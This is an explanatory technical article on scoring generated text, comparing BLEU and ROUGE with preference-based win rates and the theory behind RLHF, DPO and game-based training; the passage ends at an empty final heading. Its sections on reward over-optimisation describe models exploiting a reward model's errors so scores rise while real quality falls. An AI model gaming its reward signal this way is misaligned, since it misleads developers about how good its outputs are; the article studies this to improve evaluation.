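# Evaluating text generation by the preferences used in training, compared with BLEU and ROUGE

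## How generated text is scored and how models learn from preferences

In text generation, a computer program produces text, such as a translation, a summary of an article or a reply to a question. Most of these programs today are language models, which estimate the probabilities of what comes next and use them to build text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Evaluation means scoring how good the resulting text is. This is difficult because most inputs have many acceptable outputs. A sentence can have dozens of good translations, and a request for advice has no single right answer.

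Developers score generated text in two main ways. In the older method, a person writes an example answer, called a reference, and a program counts the words that an output shares with it. These scores are called overlap metrics, and the two best known are BLEU and ROUGE. In the newer method, a judge, either a person or another language model, looks at two outputs for the same input and picks the better one.

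Developers also use people's choices between two outputs to train a language model towards the outputs that people pick. Many then evaluate the finished model by collecting more such choices. Training and evaluation then have the same goal, which an overlap metric cannot guarantee. But if the choices are a poor guide to quality, the same error affects both training and evaluation, so the evaluation will not reveal it.

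### Overlap metrics

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where human evaluation was slow and costly. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes precision, the fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision is easy to inflate. Take the reference "the trial found no benefit from the drug". The output "the the the the" consists entirely of words from the reference, so its plain 1-gram precision is 4/4. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference has "the" twice, and the precision drops to 2/4. With g standing for each distinct n-gram in the output, the clipped precision is

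$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\{\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}\}}{\sum_{g}\text{count of } g \text{ in the output}}$$

Where an input has several references, the largest count in any one of them sets the limit. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, a study that returns to BLEU as a training signal, write the complete score as

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}w_n\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

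The weights w are normally 1/4 each, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. BP is the brevity penalty, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length. Without the penalty, short fragments would score too high. The output "the trial found no" has a precision of 1 at every n, but it has four words and the reference has eight, so the penalty is e to the power of −1 and the score falls to about 0.37.

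Because the four precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for entire test sets and added up the counts over all sentences before dividing, so zeros were rare. They are common when scoring a single short text, so people who score single outputs usually smooth the counts by adding a small amount to them. Chang and colleagues do the same in their experiments.

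ROUGE is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summarisation. A good summary has to cover the main points of its source, and so ROUGE centres on recall, the fraction of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\sum_{\text{references}}\sum_{g}\text{matching count of } g}{\sum_{\text{references}}\sum_{g}\text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}}$$

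ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. Both limit the number of matches in the same way as BLEU. Adding words to an output can never lower its recall, so many papers cap the length of summaries or report a figure that combines recall with precision.

ROUGE-L drops fixed-length n-grams and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of k words,

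$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{k},\qquad F=\frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

R is recall and P is precision. The version of F given here weights them equally, though Lin's general formula allows other balances.

### A worked example

Suppose that the reference is again "the trial found no benefit from the drug", and that two systems produce these outputs:

- Output A: "the trial found a benefit from the drug"
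- Output B: "the drug did not help patients in the study"

Output A reverses the finding. Output B is a fair paraphrase of it.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 7/8 | 3/9 |
| 2-gram precision | 5/7 | 1/8 |
| 3-gram precision | 3/6 | 0/7 |
| 4-gram precision | 1/5 | 0/6 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 7/8 | 3/8 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 7/8 | 2/8 |

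For output A, the four precisions multiply to 1/16, whose fourth root is 0.5. Output B shares only the words "the" (twice) and "drug" with the reference. Its BLEU is 0 because it shares no 3-gram with the reference.

Smoothing does not change which output scores higher. One common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision above the 1-gram, which raises output B to about 0.19 and output A to about 0.59. A second reference helps output B far more. Adding "the drug did not help the patients" raises its unsmoothed BLEU from 0 to 0.49. Output A stays at 0.5, so the false statement still scores slightly higher.

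This happens because the formulas give every word the same weight, whether it is "no" or "from", and give a synonym no more credit than an irrelevant word. The metrics can still be useful, since real outputs rarely differ by one decisive word, and a metric that fails on a pair constructed to expose this flaw may rank systems well over thousands of texts.

### Preferences and win rates

A pairwise preference is a judgment about which of two outputs for the same input is better. A reader who saw the source article would presumably choose output B over output A, and that choice, stored with the input and both texts, is one item of preference data. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) break the process that generates such data into four parts: a distribution of inputs, a source for one output, a source for the other, and a preference classifier, which gives the probability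 that the judge picks one output over the other. An experimenter can choose the inputs and the two sources freely, but the preference classifier depends on the judge.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's output to a competitor's. When the competitor is fixed, it is known as the anchor. Write x for an input, y for the model's output, y₀ for the anchor's output, and p(y ≻ y₀ | x) for the preference classifier. The win rate is then an average over all three:

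$$\text{Win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\,\big]$$

In practice, an evaluator measures a win rate by sampling inputs, getting an output from each of the two systems being compared, collecting judgments of which output is preferred, and reporting the fraction that one system wins. Zhang and Ranganath prove, under conditions they chose, that some form of win rate is the only evaluation based solely on the preference data.

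Anchors save money by reducing the number of comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 comparisons for each judge, while comparing them all against one anchor took about 16,500. For this reason, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, another popular benchmark, each use a single anchor. Both use a language model as the judge. The paper counts a tie as half a point when computing win rates.

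A win rate means little unless the reader knows the anchor, because winning 70 per cent of comparisons is harder against a strong model than against a weak one. A badly chosen anchor can also hide differences between models completely. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, the strongest of their 22 models, as the anchor, it beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models ranked among themselves.

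The usual way to turn many separate choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put forward in 1952. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their two scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}+e^{\,r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

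The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous answers, apply the same formula with one score per system.

This is a strong assumption. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under Bradley-Terry A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. (The odds multiply, so 1.5 times 2.33 gives 3.5 wins for each loss.) The formula also rules out circles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Real judges do not always fit this pattern. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point to earlier studies in which language models' verdicts did not form a consistent order.

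### Training on preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Preference training comes later, during post-training, which Lambert (2025) divides into three methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference fine-tuning trains it on comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Preference fine-tuning dominated the post-training of early chatbots and is now one stage among several. Lambert says it mostly shapes style and the qualities of an answer that are hard to specify.

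The classic recipe begins by training a reward model, a model that gives any output a single number for quality. Developers generally take a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and add a final layer that produces one score. They then fit it to pairs in which a rater has marked a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

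$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the two outputs have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss is therefore largest when the reward model scores the rejected output much higher than the chosen one.

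The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, the developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The loss also ignores how strongly a rater preferred the winner. Some developers have added a term for this, but Lambert writes that the common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference.

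Raters can rank several outputs at once rather than compare one pair at a time. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit. The developers instead kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses.

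With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Left alone, this process could carry the model a long way from ordinary text. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the model it started from,

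$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Papers often call π₀ the "reference model", a name that has nothing to do with reference texts. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting. For a single output, the reward after the penalty is

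$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If β is 0.1 and training has made an output a thousand times more likely than it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.69. The model's objective is to score as high as possible without becoming too different from the starting model.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one narrow kind of output. It also keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, since scores for unfamiliar text are less trustworthy.

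Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from a known fact about the penalised objective: for any reward function r, the model that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

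$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the input and not on the output. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same input, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

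For each pair, the DPO loss compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred output with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Training widens this gap in favour of the preferred output, giving more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while both probabilities shrink, if the rejected output's probability shrinks more. DPO trains on a stored set of comparisons and needs no fresh outputs, so it is simpler to run and takes less compute.

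All of these methods optimise a proxy for quality. Over-optimisation is training against that proxy past the point where further gains on it stop improving true quality or start to reduce it. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

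Measuring this with people would have needed a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. "True quality" in their results is therefore defined as the gold model's score.

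The standard defence is to keep the trained model within a fixed divergence from its starting point, either with the drift penalty or by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much divergence a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data allows the same small amount of extra divergence.

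### Three meanings of "the same signal"

A developer who trains a model on preferences and then reports its win rate may say that the evaluation uses the same signal as the training. This could mean any of three arrangements, which differ in the preference classifier (the last term of the win-rate formula). The same model can do well under one arrangement and badly under another.

Errors can enter at two points. Raters may choose outputs that are not better, perhaps because they are in a hurry or because a confident tone impresses them. The reward model may then incorrectly predict what the raters would choose, especially on kinds of text that were absent from its training data.

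**New human judgments.** The evaluator has people compare new outputs from the finished model, using the same kind of rater and the same instructions as in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to measure their models' win rate, which is how often people preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries. If a model has learnt to exploit a quirk of the reward model, raters who don't share that quirk can mark it down, which lowers the win rate. The method doesn't correct faults in the raters' own choices. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, and more comparisons by those labelers would have confirmed the labelers' opinion.

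An evaluator can score outputs with the same reward model that was used in training. A higher score shows that optimisation raised the reward, but not that the text improved, because exploiting the reward model's errors also raises the score. This is how over-optimisation goes unnoticed. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the scorer and its errors stay the same. DPO produces no separate reward model, but the trained and starting models together define an equivalent score for any output, the log-ratio inside the DPO loss. Checking whether that score ranks preferred outputs above rejected ones tests how well the model fits the comparisons, but is weak evidence of the quality of what it writes.

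The scorer can be a general language model instead of a classic reward model. If a language model's grades served as the reward during training, then using the same model to grade the finished system's outputs also counts as evaluation by the preferences used in training.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to score outputs or to choose between them. Like a reward model, it is a preference predictor, meaning that it stands in for human preference. A judge can be related to the training reward in several ways. It may share a base model with the reward model, have learnt from the same human comparisons, or have produced the preference labels used in training. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model produced such labels by following written guidelines. Each of these links makes it more likely, but not certain, that the judge and the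 reward model are wrong about the same outputs.

Results are easiest to misread in the last case, where the same language model labels the training pairs and later judges the finished system. Its later judgments are new, as a fresh round of human judgments would be, and they can expose errors that the reward model made in imitating it. But a high win rate shows only that the system produces text this language model prefers, and human judgments are needed to establish whether people would agree. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments has the same role, but its judgments are correct because the experimenters defined them to be, which isn't true of a judge on a public benchmark.

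## What theory says about evaluating on the training preference

A developer can use preference data to compute a model's win rate, its average reward, its training loss, and the share of stored pairs that it ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath asked which of these measure the model by the preferences in the data. They concluded that only some form of win rate does, provided two conditions hold.

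### Why only a win rate meets the conditions

In their framework, an evaluation takes a model, a distribution of inputs, an anchor and the judge's preference classifier p(y ≻ y₀ | x), and returns one number.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one input x, a model that always writes y, and an anchor that always writes y₀. It requires the evaluation to equal h(p(y ≻ y₀ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h. This function can change the spacing between scores but not their order, so an output that the judge prefers to y₀ more often always scores higher.

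Prevalence-consistency determines how the simple cases combine. Suppose a model passes a random 70% of requests to a system that scores 0.6 and the other 30% to a system that scores 0.4. The model's score must then be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The same rule applies when an evaluator mixes two sets of inputs or two anchors.

The proof breaks a complicated evaluation into simple ones. Any distribution over texts is a mixture of distributions that each produce a single text. Prevalence-consistency therefore lets us split the evaluation by input, then by the model's output, then by the anchor's output, and each split multiplies in one probability. What remains is a weighted sum over fixed triples of input, output and anchor output, and preference-consistency says that each triple contributes h(p). With φ for the evaluation, π for the model and a for the anchor,

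$$\phi=\sum_{x}p(x)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y_0}a(y_0\mid x)\;h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Conversely, any average of this form meets both conditions. If h leaves p unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the general version the h-win rate.

The proof is short because its conditions are strong. Prevalence-consistency amounts to judging models by averages. A hospital might care most about the worst 1% of a chatbot's answers, and a measure of the worst 1% does not combine linearly. The theorem's assumptions exclude that measure, but this is no reason to think it a bad one.

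The theorem also holds for any judge. New human judgments and scores from the training reward model both produce win rates under its definition, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What overlap metrics and ranking accuracy get wrong

BLEU and ROUGE violate preference-consistency. Replacing one group of raters with another that has opposite preferences should reverse the ranking of any two outputs, but it leaves BLEU and ROUGE scores unchanged because they are computed only from the output and the reference. An overlap metric could still satisfy the condition on a particular task if people's preference there rose steadily with overlap, but only measurement can show whether it does.

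BLEU computed over a whole test set also violates prevalence-consistency. It adds up the n-gram counts before multiplying the precisions, so the score for two test sets combined is not the weighted average of their separate scores. ROUGE avoids this when an evaluator scores each text separately and averages the scores.

Offline ranking accuracy is the share of stored preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred output a higher probability than the rejected one. It uses the preferences, but it weights outputs by how often they occur in the stored data, whereas prevalence-consistency requires weighting them by how often the model generates them.

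An example adapted from Zhang and Ranganath shows that a model can have perfect ranking accuracy and a low win rate. An input has three possible outputs, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and practically never prefer C to either. The starting model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the stored pairs compare only A with B. If training produces a model that writes A 9% of the time, B 1% and C 90%, the new model still gives A a higher probability than B, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. But because it usually writes C, its win rate against the starting model is about 6%.

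Real models have low ranking accuracy to begin with. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, reached 54% on a set where perfect optimisation of its training objective would typically have given about 98%. (Both figures adjust for the length of the outputs.)

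They traced much of the gap to the starting model's role in the DPO loss. Suppose that the starting model makes the rejected output eᶜ times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model orders the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With β at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 if c is 10, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Long outputs can easily produce large values of c because log-probabilities add up over tokens. A 2.8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest.

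They also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses to measure the win rate. Both rose while the model was close to its starting point. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was also still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. However, the training pairs were labelled by humans, so part of the divergence could reflect a difference between their preferences and GPT-4's.

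### Which training methods optimise a win rate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe that trains a reward model and then optimises against it, does maximise a form of win rate if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The relevant h is the logit, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the logistic curve σ. Since Bradley-Terry sets p equal to σ of the difference in scores,

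$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{logit}\,p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

The last term depends only on the anchor and the inputs, so raising the average reward raises the logit win rate by the same amount, whatever the anchor. In practice r is a learned reward model, so the guarantee applies to the win rate under that model's scores. It applies to win rates judged by people only as far as the scores match their preferences.

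Zhang and Ranganath show that directly optimising a win rate has two advantages, which they call win rate-correspondence and win rate-consistency. The first is that every improvement in the objective improves the win rate. The second is that the best value of the objective comes with the best achievable win rate. The drift penalty weakens both, because a better objective value can then reflect a smaller divergence from the starting model instead of a higher win rate.

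DPO lacks win rate-correspondence, although it aims at the same final model as penalised RLHF. In the example with outputs a, b and c, training moves 90% of the model's probability to c, the worst output. The DPO loss (with β = 1) still falls from 0.69 to 0.33, because the stored pairs don't include c and the gap between a and b has widened in the right direction.

Fresh data do not fully repair this. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which the pairs come from the current model and the anchor throughout training. Raters prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, following Bradley-Terry. The starting model, which also serves as the anchor, writes the three outputs with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Compare two candidates for the trained model:

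| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss (β = 1) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.69 | 51% |
| Candidate 2 | 0.8, 0.001, 0.199 | 0.86 | 78% |

Candidate 2 usually writes the best output but has a much higher loss because it gets the order of b and c badly wrong. The figures in the table follow from the stated probabilities. The paper reports different figures (losses of 0.51 and 0.78, win rates of 54% and 67%), but the candidates rank in the same order.

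Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs lacks both properties. If both outputs in each pair come from the starting model, the win rate of the ideal fine-tuned model against it is

$$0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{y}\big(\mathbb{E}_{y_0}[\,p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The variance measures how much the starting model's outputs differ in how often they win. If they are all equally good, fine-tuning on the winners doesn't improve the model. If the model writes very many different outputs and the judge ranks them without error, the variance is 1/12 and the fine-tuned model beats the starting model two-thirds of the time. A model that always wrote the starting model's best output would win almost every time.

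These results favour RLHF over DPO, and DPO over fine-tuning on winners. Zhang and Ranganath then tested the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with two public datasets. For each dataset they trained a judge model, relabelled the pairs with it, and used the same judge to score the finished models. So the "same signal" here is new judgments from the model that labelled the training data, and no people took part in the final evaluation.

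Fine-tuning performed about as well as the theory predicted, and so did DPO when it stayed close to the starting model. RLHF did much worse than predicted. To test whether an imperfect reward model was the cause, the researchers replaced it with the judge itself, but the results got worse at every setting. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, RLHF's win rates over the starting model fell from a range of 55% to 70% to a range of 42% to 55%, so in some runs the judge preferred the starting model more often than the trained one.

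Across the versions of win rate optimisation tested in the paper, the final training loss predicted the win rate. The choice of h, the size of the drift penalty and the source of the preference estimates did not reliably predict it. Some of the correlation between loss and win rate is built in, because the loss contains a win rate on training inputs. But the runs differed greatly in how well they optimised their objectives, and this affected the win rate more than the choice of objective did. The paper recommends running RLHF with several random seeds and selecting DPO checkpoints by a metric other than the loss, such as the win rate. The evidence comes from one small model, and larger models or better-tuned training might behave differently.

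### Two win rates from the same preferences

The theorem does not specify h, and different choices of h can produce different rankings of the same models. For example, suppose models A and B and the anchor each give one fixed answer to each of two equally common prompts. A beats the anchor 60% of the time on each prompt. B beats the anchor 99% of the time on the first prompt and 20% of the time on the second.

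| | First prompt | Second prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, win rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Model B, win rate | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.595 |
| Model A, logit | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Model B, logit | 4.60 | −1.39 | 1.60 |

Plain win rate narrowly favours A, and mean logit strongly favours B. A developer who trained by RLHF and reported plain win rate could therefore pick B in training and A in evaluation, even with the same raters and perfect knowledge of their preferences. The logit gives great weight to near-certain wins. Raising the probability of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the logit, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04.

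Zhang and Ranganath prove that every h leads to the same best model under Bradley-Terry. That model writes the highest-scoring output for each input, and it maximises the win rate against any anchor. The proof assumes that training can reach such a model. When a drift penalty or limited capacity prevents this, developers have to choose among imperfect models, and the choice of h matters. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise report that maximising a Bradley-Terry score can conflict with maximising the win rate, even when Bradley-Terry describes the preferences exactly.

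Plain win rate is easier for an evaluator to estimate than the logit version because it needs only one vote per comparison. A single vote gives an estimated probability of 0 or 1, whose logit is infinite, so the logit version needs repeated votes on the same pair or a model of the preferences.

### Dependence on prompts, anchors and sampling

The example is also sensitive to the mix of prompts. If the first prompt makes up 51% of requests instead of 50%, B's plain win rate rises to 0.603 and B overtakes A. A benchmark whose prompts differ slightly from real use can therefore reverse a close result even if every judgment is correct.

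Changing the anchor can also reverse which model has the higher win rate, even if the judge fits Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose one model always writes an output with a score of 0, while an erratic model writes outputs with scores of 3 and −3 equally often. Against a weak anchor with a score of −2, the steady model wins 88% of comparisons and the erratic one 63%. Against a strong anchor with a score of 2, the steady model wins 12% and the erratic one 37%. Against either anchor, the two models have the same mean logit. Under Bradley-Terry, then, the logit win rate ranks models in the same order whatever the anchor, unlike the plain win rate.

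Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect with language models as judges. They compared the ranking from each of 22 anchors with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely. With one judge, τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. Changing the anchor mattered about as much as changing the judge.

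Win rates also depend on how evaluators sample outputs. The win-rate formula assumes that the model and the anchor produce their outputs independently. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) instead used the same source of randomness for the models in each comparison. Similar models then tied more often, and their ranking by average win rate changed.

### Cyclic preferences

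Pooling several people's choices can produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose one rater ranks three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry rules out this kind of cycle.

We can still compute a win rate here, but the ranking it gives depends entirely on the anchor. With C as the anchor, B wins two-thirds of its comparisons and A wins one-third, so B ranks above A. Yet when raters compare A and B directly, they prefer A two times in three.

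*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a standard random model of rankings with at least three raters, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible responses grows. Any cycle rules out a perfect reward model, but one cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges chose consistently among sets of three models on each instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt.

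They found no cycles among 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after averaging over instructions and both orders of presentation. However, the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent with one another, and the ranking changed with the choice of anchor model. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the ranking's Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's from 0.82 to 0.86. When whole models are compared, anchor dependence looks like a more common problem than cycles.

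### Raters who disagree

A pooled preference records how many people favour an output but not how strongly. To show what this omission can hide, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assigns each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and assumes that each user chooses between outputs according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter s sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

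A numerical version of their construction uses s = 5. About 20% of users get a utility of 1 from output a and 0 from every other output. The remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always votes for a, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because its utilities differ by only 0.1. As a result, every output beats every other exactly half the time, even though a's average utility is about 0.20 and that of the others is about 0.08. Collecting more single votes from anonymous users cannot reveal this difference, since every output has the same win rate.

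Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. When each user provides one comparison and s is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with s if a limit on drift confines the model to outputs that raters seldom compared with each other. This happens because the single reward model fits the frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare ones, and training then relies on the rare ones.

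These are worst cases, with populations constructed to produce the problem. They also assume that utility can be compared between people, which many economists would dispute. The underlying problem is harder to dismiss, because an evaluation that collects new judgments from the same population pools them in the same way. An evaluator who knows each rater's group can report a separate win rate for each group, which would reveal a minority's disagreement that the overall rate hides.

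### Replacing the fixed anchor with a game

One response to cycles and anchor dependence is to let the anchor vary. Munos and colleagues train a model to do as well as possible against whichever rival is worst for it:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\text{Win rate of }\pi\text{ against }\pi'$$

This defines a game between two models. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium strategy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other strategy. In the cycle of A, B and C, it produces each output a third of the time. The method needs a model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, but it doesn't need a reward model or the Bradley-Terry assumption. Zhang and Ranganath count it as another form of win rate optimisation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*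 (2026) explains that the game has exactly one equilibrium if both players are also penalised for drifting from the starting model.

The equilibrium also changes more smoothly as the mix of raters changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of rater in nearly equal numbers whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny shift in the numbers makes a model trained with RLHF switch from always producing one output to always producing another, while the equilibrium stays close to an even mixture. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar argument about a population split equally between two options. A small error in the reward model can lead the trained model to choose one option almost every time, leaving half the people dissatisfied.

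Swamy and colleagues train one model instead of two opponents. The model produces several outputs for the same input, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. They prove that this method approaches the equilibrium. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about text.

Game-based training also helps with disagreement among raters, but only partly. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from single comparisons, about s/2, with or without a limit on drift. This is much lower than RLHF's worst case, but some distortion remains because the comparisons carry too little information about how strongly people feel.

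A model trained this way can also get a mediocre score on a benchmark with a fixed anchor. In the cycle, if the anchor is C, the equilibrium wins half of its comparisons, while a model that always writes B wins two-thirds. The benchmark would rank B higher, although a model that always writes A would beat B. An evaluation that matched the training objective would have to search for the rival that does best against the model, which takes far more work than comparing the model with one anchor.

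### Preference, quality and learned predictors

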